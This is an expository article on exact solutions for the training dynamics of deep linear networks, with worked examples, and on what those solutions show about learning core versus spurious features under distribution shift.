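# Exact solutions of linear neural networks and what they show about learning core and spurious features

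## Linear networks, distribution shift, and core and spurious features

A linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear activation functions that ordinary networks apply between layers. It can compute only linear functions, which are weighted sums of its inputs, but its training resembles that of ordinary networks and in some cases can be described exactly with mathematics. Trained networks often rely on spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but not in later data. The exact solutions distinguish three causes of this failure, which can occur together. These solutions exist only under specific conditions on the data and the starting weights, and they carry over only partly to nonlinear networks.

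### A linear network and its training

A linear network with two layers multiplies its input x by one weight matrix and then by another:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

Deeper networks add more matrices to the product W₂W₁. This product is itself a single matrix, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, say its expressive power is the same as that of least-squares regression. The second layer does change the training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the model as linear in its inputs but highly nonlinear in its parameters. They compare solvable models of this kind to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which provides intuition about systems that nobody can solve.

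Training needs a measure of error. The squared loss is half the average of ‖y − f(x)‖² over the training examples, where y is the label, the correct output for x. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated small steps, each in the direction along which the loss falls fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a differential equation. For the two-layer network, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived equations that, up to the choice of time unit, read:

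dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ

The superscript T denotes the transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Σ is the input covariance, the average of xxᵀ for inputs with mean zero. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input coordinate, and its other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. C is the input-output correlation, the average of yxᵀ, with one entry for each output-input pair. These entries are average products, so doubling the scale of an input doubles its entries in C, and they are not limited to between −1 and 1 as correlation coefficients are.

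The equations depend on the data only through Σ and C, so two datasets with the same Σ and C train a linear network identically from the same starting weights, even if their images look very different. While the weights are small, W₂W₁Σ is negligible next to C, so the input-output correlation drives the first stage of learning. The bracket is zero once W₂W₁Σ equals C, and the network then computes the training optimum, which is the linear predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution.

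The exact solutions describe C through its singular value decomposition. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a factor called a singular value. The decomposition consists of these directions and singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The input and output directions coincide in this example, but in general they differ.

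Each matched pair of directions is a mode, and the singular value is its strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) interprets the modes of a network that maps items to their properties. Each mode links a group of items that vary together with a group of properties that vary together, and its strength measures how strongly the two groups are associated. For example, one mode might distinguish the animals in a list from the plants and link the animals to the ability to move.

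The mathematics is simplest when the inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled and rotated so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Σ is then the identity matrix, and training depends on the data only through C. For suitable starting weights, Saxe and colleagues found a closed-form learning curve for each mode, with the curves for stronger modes rising sooner.

### Why a linear function can have nonlinear training

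The smallest linear network with two layers has one input, one hidden unit and one output. With weights a and b, it computes f(x) = abx. If x has variance 1 and the average of xy is s, the loss is ½(s − ab)² plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights.

Ordinary regression has a single weight w in place of the product, and gradient flow gives dw/dt = s − w. That is a linear equation: w moves fastest at the start and slows as it nears s. With two weights the equations become

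da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Now how fast each weight changes depends on the other weight, and expanding the equations gives cubic terms. The training dynamics are therefore nonlinear in a and b, even though the function is linear in x.

Let s be 1 and let both weights start at 0.01, so their product is 0.0001. The product grows at the rate 2ab(s − ab), which is about 0.0002 per unit of time at first. A single weight that started at 0.0001 would at first grow about five thousand times as fast. As a and b grow, they speed up each other's growth, so the product stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at s.

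The loss is also no longer bowl-shaped. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of ½. The gradient is zero there, but the loss can still fall in some direction, so the point is a saddle. Training slows near saddles, which produces a plateau in the loss curve. According to Wendin and Altafini, deep linear networks with squared loss have saddles and global minima but no other local minima, so training can stall without ending in a poor local minimum.

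The size of the initial weights determines how much of this behaviour appears. Small initial weights favour rich training, in which the hidden layer's features change substantially. In lazy training, the weights barely move and the features stay as they were at initialisation, even though the network's output comes to fit the data.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves a linear network exactly and extends the theory to nonlinear ones. Its key qualitative predictions still held in experiments that broke its assumptions, but it lists the extension to deep nonlinear networks as a main difficulty. Linear networks also cannot learn some tasks at all. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the core signal is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No linear function can compute it, so the analysis needs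 a nonlinear network.

### Distribution shift and two kinds of feature

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it later handles. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a classifier for cows and camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert, so a network can minimise its training error by classifying the landscape. It then misclassifies cows on a beach.

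The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning a part of the input whose relation to the label is the same in training and after the shift. The landscape is a spurious feature, or shortcut. It predicts the label in training, but after the shift it predicts the label differently or not at all.

To measure this problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". In training, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The test set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. The bird is therefore the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

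Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including those with rare combinations of bird and background. Its average test accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, was 97.3%. On the worst of the four combinations, it was 60.0%. Labeling errors may explain some of that gap, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in which three landbird species are labeled "waterbird".

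Two other benchmarks recur in this literature. In Colored-MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits, images are labelled by whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, with a random 25% of labels flipped. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the training environment, but in only 10% of test images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014). The usual task is to predict whether hair is blond or dark, with gender as the spurious feature. Blond men are the rare group, making up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

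Formal definitions of core and spurious features differ slightly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as core if its distribution given the label stays the same. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) instead requires that the distribution of the label given the feature stay the same. These definitions conflict when the labels change in frequency. If waterbirds become rarer, pictures of waterbirds look as they did before, but a blurred picture is now less likely to show one.

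*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a spurious feature must carry information about the label in training that the core feature lacks. The background in Waterbirds would not qualify if the bird alone determined the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition. The choice of definition matters less in a model simple enough for its spurious feature to meet all three.

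### A running example with two inputs

Ye and colleagues supply such a model, which extends an earlier example by Arjovsky and colleagues. In its smallest version there is one core input, x₁, and one spurious input, x₂:

- x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1.
- y = x₁ + core noise.
- x₂ = y + spurious noise in training, and x₂ = spurious noise alone at test.

The two noise terms have mean zero and are independent of x₁ and of each other. The core input helps to produce the label, and in training the label helps to produce the spurious input, much as the kind of bird determined the choice of background in Waterbirds. At test, the label no longer affects the spurious input. The behaviour then depends on the sizes of the two noise terms, and two settings show its range.

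| | Noisy-core case | Clean-core case |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of core noise | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Variance of spurious noise | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of x₁y, training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Average of x₂y, training | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average of x₂y, test | 0 | 0 |

The average of x₂y in training equals the variance of y, which is 1 plus the variance of the core noise. The input covariance is the same in both cases because x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, and their covariance is 1. The only difference that affects gradient flow on a linear network is therefore the average of x₂y, which is 1.4 in one case and 1.1 in the other.

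Two properties of the example limit how directly the closed-form curve applies to it. First, its inputs are correlated, so they are not whitened. Second, its label is a single number, so C has only one row and therefore one mode. The input direction of that mode mixes x₁ and x₂, so the core and spurious features are not separate modes.

A linear network of any depth reduces in this example to two coefficients, v₁ on the core input and v₂ on the spurious one. Substituting the test distribution into the squared error gives

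test error = (1 − v₁)² + core noise variance + v₂² × spurious noise variance

where the error is the plain average of the squared difference, without the factor of one half. Reliance on the spurious feature can thus do harm in two ways. Weight on x₂ adds noise to the prediction, and if it takes the place of weight on x₁, part of the real signal goes missing. The best coefficients at test are v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, which leave only the core noise.

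A predictor that copies x₂ can have a low training error but a high test error. In the noisy-core case, its training error is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a predictor that copies x₁, but its test error is 1.5, worse than the 1.4 from always predicting zero. In the clean-core case, copying x₂ gives a training error of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for copying x₁, and the test error is again 1.5.

The benchmarks include both cases. Ye and colleagues put the core noise of Waterbirds at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, so it resembles the clean-core case. Colored-MNIST resembles the noisy-core case, since the digit disagrees with the label in 25% of training images and the colour in only 10% or 20%. A method that works on one benchmark may not work on the other.

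There are three possible explanations for why training leaves weight on x₂. The first is that the network learns the spurious feature first, because that feature has the larger input-output correlation. The second is that the spurious feature is part of the best fit to the training data, so any network that reaches the training optimum must use it. The third is that the network learns the core feature but its last layer uses it poorly. In that case, last-layer retraining should fix most of the problem, because it keeps the learned features fixed and refits only the final layer on data without the spurious correlation. More than one explanation can be true of the same network. For instance, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found in a linear model that shortcut features both converge faster and have more influence on the output after convergence.

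## The closed-form solution of a linear network's training

Saxe and colleagues obtained their learning curves by choosing starting weights for which the modes do not interact. Each mode then follows its own equation, and the time needed to learn it is roughly inversely proportional to its strength.

### Earlier results

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out where training can end for a network whose hidden layer may be narrower than its input and output layers. With p hidden units, W₂W₁ can represent at most p modes. They proved that the squared loss has a single minimum, apart from changes to the weights that leave W₂W₁ the same, and that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. For whitened inputs, W₂W₁ at the minimum contains the p strongest modes of C.

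A network that has learned any other set of p modes is at a saddle. With five modes and two hidden units, for example, one of the ten possible pairs of modes gives the minimum and the other nine give saddles. There are also saddles where the network has learned fewer than p modes. In a related paper, Baldi noted that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead downhill from them.

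Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, found a formula for the whole course of training when the starting weights are balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Fukumizu stacked W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to form one tall matrix R. For whitened inputs and a suitable unit of time, RRᵀ then obeys

d(RRᵀ)/dt = S̃RRᵀ + RRᵀS̃ − (RRᵀ)²

where S̃ is a square matrix with Cᵀ and C in its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation with a known solution. The solution contains matrix exponentials and a matrix inverse that combine all the modes, so it does not directly show when the network learns each one. Later papers extended this approach, including *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) to other starting weights and *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) to training with a penalty added to the loss.

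### Separating the modes

Saxe and colleagues start from the two-layer gradient flow equations given earlier, but multiply the left sides by a time constant τ, the inverse of the learning rate. They assume whitened inputs, which removes Σ from both equations, and then write C as its singular value decomposition, USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are the output directions, and S has the mode strengths s₁, s₂ and so on along its diagonal.

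The weights can use the same directions as coordinates. Setting W₁ = AVᵀ and W₂ = UB gives

τ dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA)

τ dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ

This changes only the coordinates, so the network and its training stay the same. It helps because the target S is now diagonal, with one entry for each mode.

Let aᵢ be column i of A, which holds the weights from input direction i to the hidden units. Let bᵢ be row i of B, which holds the weights from the hidden units to output direction i. Both are lists of numbers with one entry per hidden unit. The equation for aᵢ is

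τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − the sum over all j ≠ i of (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ

and the equation for bᵢ is the same with the letters a and b exchanged. The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is the strength with which the network currently represents mode i.

The first part of the equation pulls aᵢ and bᵢ towards each other and makes them grow until their dot product equals sᵢ. The second part makes different modes compete. If aᵢ and bⱼ overlap, an input along direction i produces an unwanted output along direction j, and training pushes the two vectors towards a right angle. This competition makes the equations hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights.

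Saxe and colleagues avoided it by starting the vectors in alignment. They gave each mode its own direction rᵢ in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the others, and started both aᵢ and bᵢ as multiples of rᵢ. Every dot product between different modes is then zero, so the second part of the equation vanishes. The remaining part changes aᵢ only along bᵢ, which also lies along rᵢ, so the vectors keep their directions and the modes never compete.

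An aligned start requires computing the singular value decomposition of C before training, which ordinary training doesn't do. The solution's practical value therefore depends on how well it describes networks that start from random weights.

### The learning curve of one mode

Once aᵢ and bᵢ stay on a fixed line, a single number describes each. If we call these numbers a and b, dropping the index, they follow the same equations as the network with one hidden unit: τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab). A large network with an aligned start therefore behaves like a collection of these one-unit networks, one for each mode.

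The quantity a² − b² stays constant during training because a² and b² change at the same rate. Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b turns the left sides into the rates of change of a² and b² (times τ), and both right sides into 2ab(s − ab). Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry of the loss: doubling a and halving b leaves the product ab, and so the loss, unchanged.

The network's output depends only on the product u = ab. By the product rule,

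τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If a and b start equal, they remain equal, and a² + b² is simply 2u. This leaves an equation with only one unknown:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Small random weights come close to this case because the random vectors into and out of the hidden layer have about the same length. Saxe and colleagues also solved the equations for unequal a and b and found that, when the weights start small, the time needed to learn a mode depends on its strength in the same way.

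The equation for u is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Moving everything that contains u to one side gives du/(u(s − u)) = 2dt/τ, and integrating both sides from the starting strength u₀ gives the time at which the mode reaches strength u:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Solving for u gives the learning curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

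The curve is S-shaped. At first u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

A mode's learning time depends mainly on the factor 1/s, because the logarithm changes slowly. A mode twice as strong therefore takes a little more than half as long to learn.

### Plateaus and sudden drops in the loss

Suppose that τ is 1 and the data contain two modes, of strengths s = 2 and s = 1, with u starting at 0.001 for both. The stronger mode reaches half its final value at t = ¼ ln(1999) ≈ 1.90 and the weaker one at t = ½ ln(999) ≈ 3.45. The loss in the table is half the sum of the squared gaps s − u, excluding the part that no linear function can remove.

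| Time | Mode of strength 2 | Mode of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.39 |
| 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 2.50 | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 3.45 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss barely moves during the first unit of time, because all the weights start near zero, which is a saddle point of the loss. It then falls by more than half during the next unit. The loss falls more slowly between the rises of the two modes, but it doesn't flatten, because the weaker mode starts to rise just as the stronger one finishes.

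Starting both modes at smaller values separates their rises. The formula implies that a mode takes 2.2τ/s to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, regardless of its starting strength u₀, but the wait before this rise grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀. If both modes start at one millionth, the stronger one goes from 10% to 90% between t ≈ 3.1 and t ≈ 4.2, and the loss drops from 2.1 to 0.5. The weaker mode doesn't reach 10% until t ≈ 5.8, by which time the loss has fallen only to 0.4. During this second plateau, the network is near one of Baldi and Hornik's saddles, with the strong mode learned and the weak one still close to zero.

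### What depth changes

The derivation extends to a network with L weight matrices. An aligned start now requires the output directions of each layer to match the input directions of the next, so that a mode passes through the whole network without mixing with others. Each mode then has one number per layer. If these numbers start equal, their product u obeys

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With L = 2 this is the logistic equation again. With L = 1 it becomes τ du/dt = s − u, which describes ordinary regression, and every mode covers the same fraction of the distance from its initial to its final value in the same time, regardless of its strength. For whitened inputs, a network learns strong modes first only because it has more than one layer.

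The next table applies the equation to the same two modes, again with τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001.

| Weight matrices | Half-time, strength 2 | Half-time, strength 1 | Rise from 10% to 90%, strength 2 | Rise from 10% to 90%, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 15.53 | 0.64 | 1.80 |

With four matrices, the modes take longer to start rising but then rise faster. The stronger mode is 90% complete at t ≈ 8.0, more than six units of time before the weaker one reaches 10%, so the loss now has a clear plateau between its two drops. For more than two matrices and a small u₀, the delay before a mode rises is approximately τ/((L − 2) s u₀^(1 − 2/L)). This delay is still proportional to 1/s but grows as a power of 1/u₀ rather than logarithmically.

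The shape of the loss near zero explains the longer wait. With two matrices, the loss curves downward in some directions from the saddle at zero, so the weights leave it exponentially fast, but with three or more, the loss there is flat to second order. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that networks with more than one hidden layer have saddles with no direction of downward curvature, and also proved a 1989 conjecture that linear networks of any depth have no poor local minima.

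The comparison in the table keeps the learning rate fixed, but real training takes steps of finite size, and deeper networks need smaller steps to remain stable. Saxe and colleagues estimated that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/L. With that rate, the number of steps approaches a finite limit as layers are added, although the extra delay is proportional to 1/u₀ and can still be long.

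They tested this prediction on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, counting the input as a layer. When the initial weights were aligned, the learning time levelled off with depth, and the best learning rate fell as predicted. The learning time kept growing with depth when they used random Gaussian weights, even though they had scaled these weights to preserve the average size of signals. It stopped growing with depth when they used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal exactly.

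### Random starting weights and a nonlinear network

To test the formula for the learning curve, Saxe and colleagues built a dataset of 32 items with 1,000 features each. A branching tree with five levels generated the features, so items on nearby branches tended to share them. The inputs were orthogonal, as the theory requires. For seven of the modes, they compared the formula's curves with those of a simulated linear network with small random starting weights and those of a network with the same layers and a tanh activation function. Tanh is an S-shaped function that is almost linear for small inputs and flattens for large ones.

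Saxe and colleagues call the formula a reasonable approximation to both networks. The simulated networks reached half-learning somewhat later than predicted, which they attribute to competition between modes and, in the nonlinear network, to the flattening of tanh. They warn that the nonlinear match "is likely to be problem dependent". A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear, so agreement early in training is expected, but they do not expect the solution to stay accurate once the weights grow large enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

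Later work explains why a solution that assumes aligned starting weights also fits linear networks trained from random ones. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed a network whose second layer starts at zero and whose first layer starts with small random orthogonal columns. They found that training has two phases when the starting weights are very small. In the first, the network's directions turn towards those of C while its mode strengths and loss hardly change, which is why they call the alignment silent. The strengths begin to grow in the second phase, when the network is already close to an aligned start.

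The first phase takes a fixed amount of time, but the second takes time proportional to ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the starting scale. At time t, the network has learned the modes whose strength exceeds about ln(1/ρ)/(2t), provided it has enough hidden units. The half-time formula gives the same threshold for small u₀, with u₀ in place of ρ and τ = 1. In simulations with 500 inputs, the alignment and loss curves approached the predicted limits as the starting weights shrank. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) uses a different method to derive an explicit solution from random starting weights, for a symmetric matrix model in the limit of large size.

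Later work supports the basic pattern within this family of models. The review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) describes deep linear networks as approximating the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation one mode at a time. Simon and colleagues report the same bias toward strong modes across many later analyses, and they list smaller starting weights, greater depth and noisier gradients among the factors that strengthen it.

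### Test error and early stopping

The learning curve describes how a network fits its training data. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) extended it to the error on new data. In the paper's model, a linear "teacher" network with a few modes produces labels, and a linear "student" network trains on those labels with random noise added. The test uses new inputs with noise-free labels, so the relation between input and label doesn't shift between training and test.

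Let M be the matrix that the teacher computes and W the matrix that the student computes. For whitened inputs the errors are

training error = ‖W − C‖² / ‖C‖²

test error = ‖W − M‖² / ‖M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 on either measure. The student moves towards C, which is M plus noise, so the test error depends on how the noise changes the modes.

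Lampinen and Ganguli answered this with random matrix theory, which describes the singular values of large matrices with random entries. Noise alone produces many weak modes. If the ratio of outputs to inputs is r, and the noise has the scale they chose, these modes have strengths between 1 − √r and 1 + √r. A teacher mode of strength m stands out from them only if m is greater than the fourth root of r. Its strength in the training data is then

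√((1 + m²)(r + m²)) / m

which is larger than m, and the noise also rotates its directions slightly. A teacher mode below the threshold leaves no usable trace in the data.

For 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the sizes used in their simulations, the noise modes' strengths range from 0.29 to 1.71. A teacher mode of strength 3 appears in the data with strength 3.25. If τ is 1 and all modes start at 0.001, the student half-learns the teacher's mode by t ≈ 1.24 but even the strongest noise mode only by t ≈ 2.18. According to their formulas, the test error is below 0.2 at t = 1.5. If training continues to the end, a student with 50 hidden units fits all the noise, and its test error rises to about 5.6, far worse than always predicting zero.

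Early stopping is therefore optimal for gradient descent in this model, because it ends training after the network has learned the signal but before it has learned most of the noise. Fukumizu found a related effect in 1998. When a network had more hidden units than the true function needed, its test error was lowest partway through training. In both cases, early stopping protects against noise only if the noise has weaker modes than the signal. A mode's learning curve depends only on its strength, so early stopping would not remove a spurious feature that forms a strong mode.

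Stopping early still leaves some avoidable error. With several teacher modes, no single stopping time suits them all, because the strongest has already grown too large by the time the weaker ones appear. Lampinen and Ganguli proposed computing the modes of C directly and shrinking each to its best value, which in the example is about 2.75 instead of 3.25. They proved that this method does at least as well as gradient descent with the best stopping time.

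The same theory explains why networks learn random labels more slowly than real ones. Lampinen and Ganguli replaced the teacher's labels with random ones of the same overall variance. This spread the variance, which had been concentrated in a few strong modes, over many weak ones, which take longer to learn.

In simulations, students with an aligned start matched the predicted training and test errors very closely. Students with random starts lagged slightly but reached almost the same minimum test error. The lag was much longer with three hidden layers because the directions were still aligning when the mode strengths began to grow, but the minimum error still matched.

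### Transfer between tasks

Lampinen and Ganguli also asked when training on one task helps with another. Their two tasks shared inputs and a network but had separate outputs. They defined the transfer benefit for a task as the network's best test error on it when trained on that task alone minus its best test error when trained on both.

The benefit depends on the strengths of the teachers' modes and on how closely their input directions match, but not on their output directions. Two tasks can therefore help each other if they rely on the same input features, even if they require completely different responses to those features.

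For two tasks with one mode each, both of strength m, the combined teacher has modes of strength m√(1 + q) and m√(1 − q), where q measures how closely the input directions match and ranges from 0 to 1. For example, if each task has 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a mode of strength 0.8, the threshold for one task alone is 0.84, so the student cannot learn either task separately. Together the tasks have 100 outputs, which raises the threshold to 1. But if their input directions are identical, the shared mode has strength 1.13, so the student can learn it.

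Transfer can also hurt performance. Joint training strengthens what the tasks share but weakens the mode that represents their difference, so a task with a fairly strong mode of its own does worse when its partner's input direction is a poor match. Transfer has little effect on a task with a very strong mode.

These patterns also appeared when Lampinen and Ganguli trained nonlinear networks with leaky ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs unchanged and scale down negative ones. The networks still learned in stages and overfit at the end, and transfer had qualitatively similar effects. However, the nonlinear networks, especially the deeper ones, began to overfit earlier than the linear networks. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that a noise mode in a nonlinear network can grow by using a strong mode the network has already learned, which cannot happen in a linear network with perpendicular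 modes.

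## Which assumptions the exact solutions need

The closed-form learning curve assumes whitened inputs, aligned starting weights, squared loss and infinitely small steps. Ordinary training meets none of these assumptions exactly. Later work has solved the equations for many more starting weights, but the whitening assumption is much harder to drop, and data with a spurious feature usually violate it.

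### Starting weights that already hold knowledge

Fukumizu's solution needs only balanced weights, so it covers networks whose modes start out mixed. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Dominé, Braun and colleagues, 2023) rewrites it in terms of the modes of the task and of the starting network, which removes the growing exponentials that made it numerically unstable. The starting weights can come from training on an earlier task. In 50 networks with random sizes and data, the gap between the formula and ordinary gradient descent shrank as the learning rate decreased.

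The solution shows how mixed modes separate. In a network with two inputs and two outputs, the unwanted link from one mode's input to the other mode's output stays near zero if the weights start small. If the weights start somewhat larger, the link grows, peaks before the network has fully learned the modes, and then disappears.

The solution also predicts how much the network forgets. After training to convergence on a second task with input-output correlation C₂, the network has a loss on the first task of ½‖C₂ − C₁‖² plus a constant, regardless of which balanced weights it started from. This prediction fails for networks with tanh or ReLU activations (ReLU sets negative inputs to zero), because their weights quickly become unbalanced.

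From some balanced starting points, gradient flow never reaches the solution. Suppose a network with one hidden unit and weights a and b has learned ab = −s, with s > 0, and must now learn ab = s. Balance means a² = b², so b = −a, and gradient flow preserves this relation. The product ab = −a² can never rise above zero, so training ends at the saddle a = b = 0. In simulations by Dominé and colleagues, numerical noise pushed the network off the saddle, but only after a long delay.

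### λ-balanced weights

*From Lazy to Rich* avoids this trap by letting the two layers start at different scales. It calls weights λ-balanced if

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix. The number λ measures how much larger the second layer is than the first, and gradient flow keeps it constant. Balanced weights have λ = 0.

The network with one hidden unit shows what λ does. There, λ = b² − a², and since (a² + b²)² = (b² − a²)² + 4a²b², the earlier equation τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) becomes

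τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

For λ = 0 and positive u, this is the logistic equation. If |λ| is much larger than u, the square root is nearly |λ| and the equation becomes τ du/dt = |λ|(s − u), which is ordinary regression at a different speed. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the earlier modes of strengths 2 and 1 have half-times of 1.90 and 3.45 for λ = 0, but both half-times are about 0.07 for λ = 10. A large λ of either sign thus makes training lazy, and the strong and weak modes are learned in about the same time.

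In a network with more inputs than outputs, the sign of λ matters too. Training is lazy if the second layer is much larger. If the first layer is much larger, the hidden units start with input directions that cannot fit the task. Training then looks lazy at first and becomes rich later, when those directions turn.

*From Lazy to Rich* argues that λ-balance is realistic because standard random weights satisfy it on average, and each entry of the matrix approaches its target as the layers widen. But the matrix as a whole may not converge. If all layers widen in proportion, the small errors add up, and the singular values stay spread out instead of all approaching |λ|. The solution also requires the number of hidden units to equal the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller, which is one in the running example.

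### Other losses

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared loss. The softmax function turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Computing the gradient then requires more information about the data than Σ and C contain, and the softmax makes each probability depend on all the outputs.

*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) makes these equations manageable with an initialization built from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. The modes follow independent S-shaped curves only while they are very small. They soon grow beyond that range and begin to affect one another, and convergence becomes slower and can be non-monotonic. Cross-entropy also changes which predictor training finally approaches, as the later discussion of margins explains.

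### Finite steps and noise

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled the estimation error as random noise added to gradient flow. They assumed whitened Gaussian inputs and weights that stay balanced and aligned throughout training, which noise does not guarantee. Each mode then follows its own random equation. For two layers and noise-free labels, the variance of the fluctuations per unit of time is

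8(η/B)u²(s − u)²

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The fluctuations are largest when the mode is half learned and vanish when u reaches s, so the mode ends where gradient flow would take it. If the labels contain noise, the fluctuations continue and u ends up spread around s, with a variance roughly proportional to η/B.

In experiments with four- and six-layer networks, stochastic gradient descent still learned strong modes first, although the weights were not fully balanced or aligned. The timing matched the continuous model less closely. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous model took 30.

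### Correlated inputs

Whitening can be dropped at little cost if the modes' input directions are also principal directions of Σ, meaning perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated. If k is the input variance along a mode's direction, then for an aligned and balanced start

τ du/dt = 2u(s − ku)

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses the closed-form solution of this equation. The mode ends at s/k instead of s, but its initial growth rate is still 2s/τ. Corlouer and colleagues suggest that their results would probably hold under the same condition.

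The noisy-core case does not quite meet this condition. Its input-output correlation points along (1, 1.4), and the nearest principal direction of Σ points along (1, 1.28). This small mismatch has a large effect because the inputs vary about ten times as much along that principal direction as along the other one. A network that starts with small weights first grows coefficients in the ratio 1 to 1.4, but the training optimum is 0.2 on the core input and 0.8 on the spurious one, so the ratio has to become 1 to 4 during training.

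Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analysed such a turn. In their model, the inputs have the same variance in every direction except one, the spike, where it is larger. The network has two layers, one output and small starting weights. They chose one axis along C and a second, perpendicular to it, in the plane that contains C and the training optimum. If w₁ and w₂ are the first-layer weights along these axes and R = w₁² + w₂², training follows

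τ dw₁/dt = c√R − (pw₁ − rw₂)R

τ dw₂/dt = (rw₁ − qw₂)R

Here c is the length of C, p and q are the input variances along the two axes, and r is the size of the covariance between them. This description's error stays proportional to the scale of the starting weights throughout training.

At first w₂ stays close to zero, and w₁ follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as with whitened inputs. Once w₁ levels off, the term rw₁ drives w₂, and the network turns towards the optimum. This later phase occurs only if r is nonzero, so it doesn't occur with whitened inputs or when C lies along a principal direction. In a simulation with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units, the two equations closely matched the full network.

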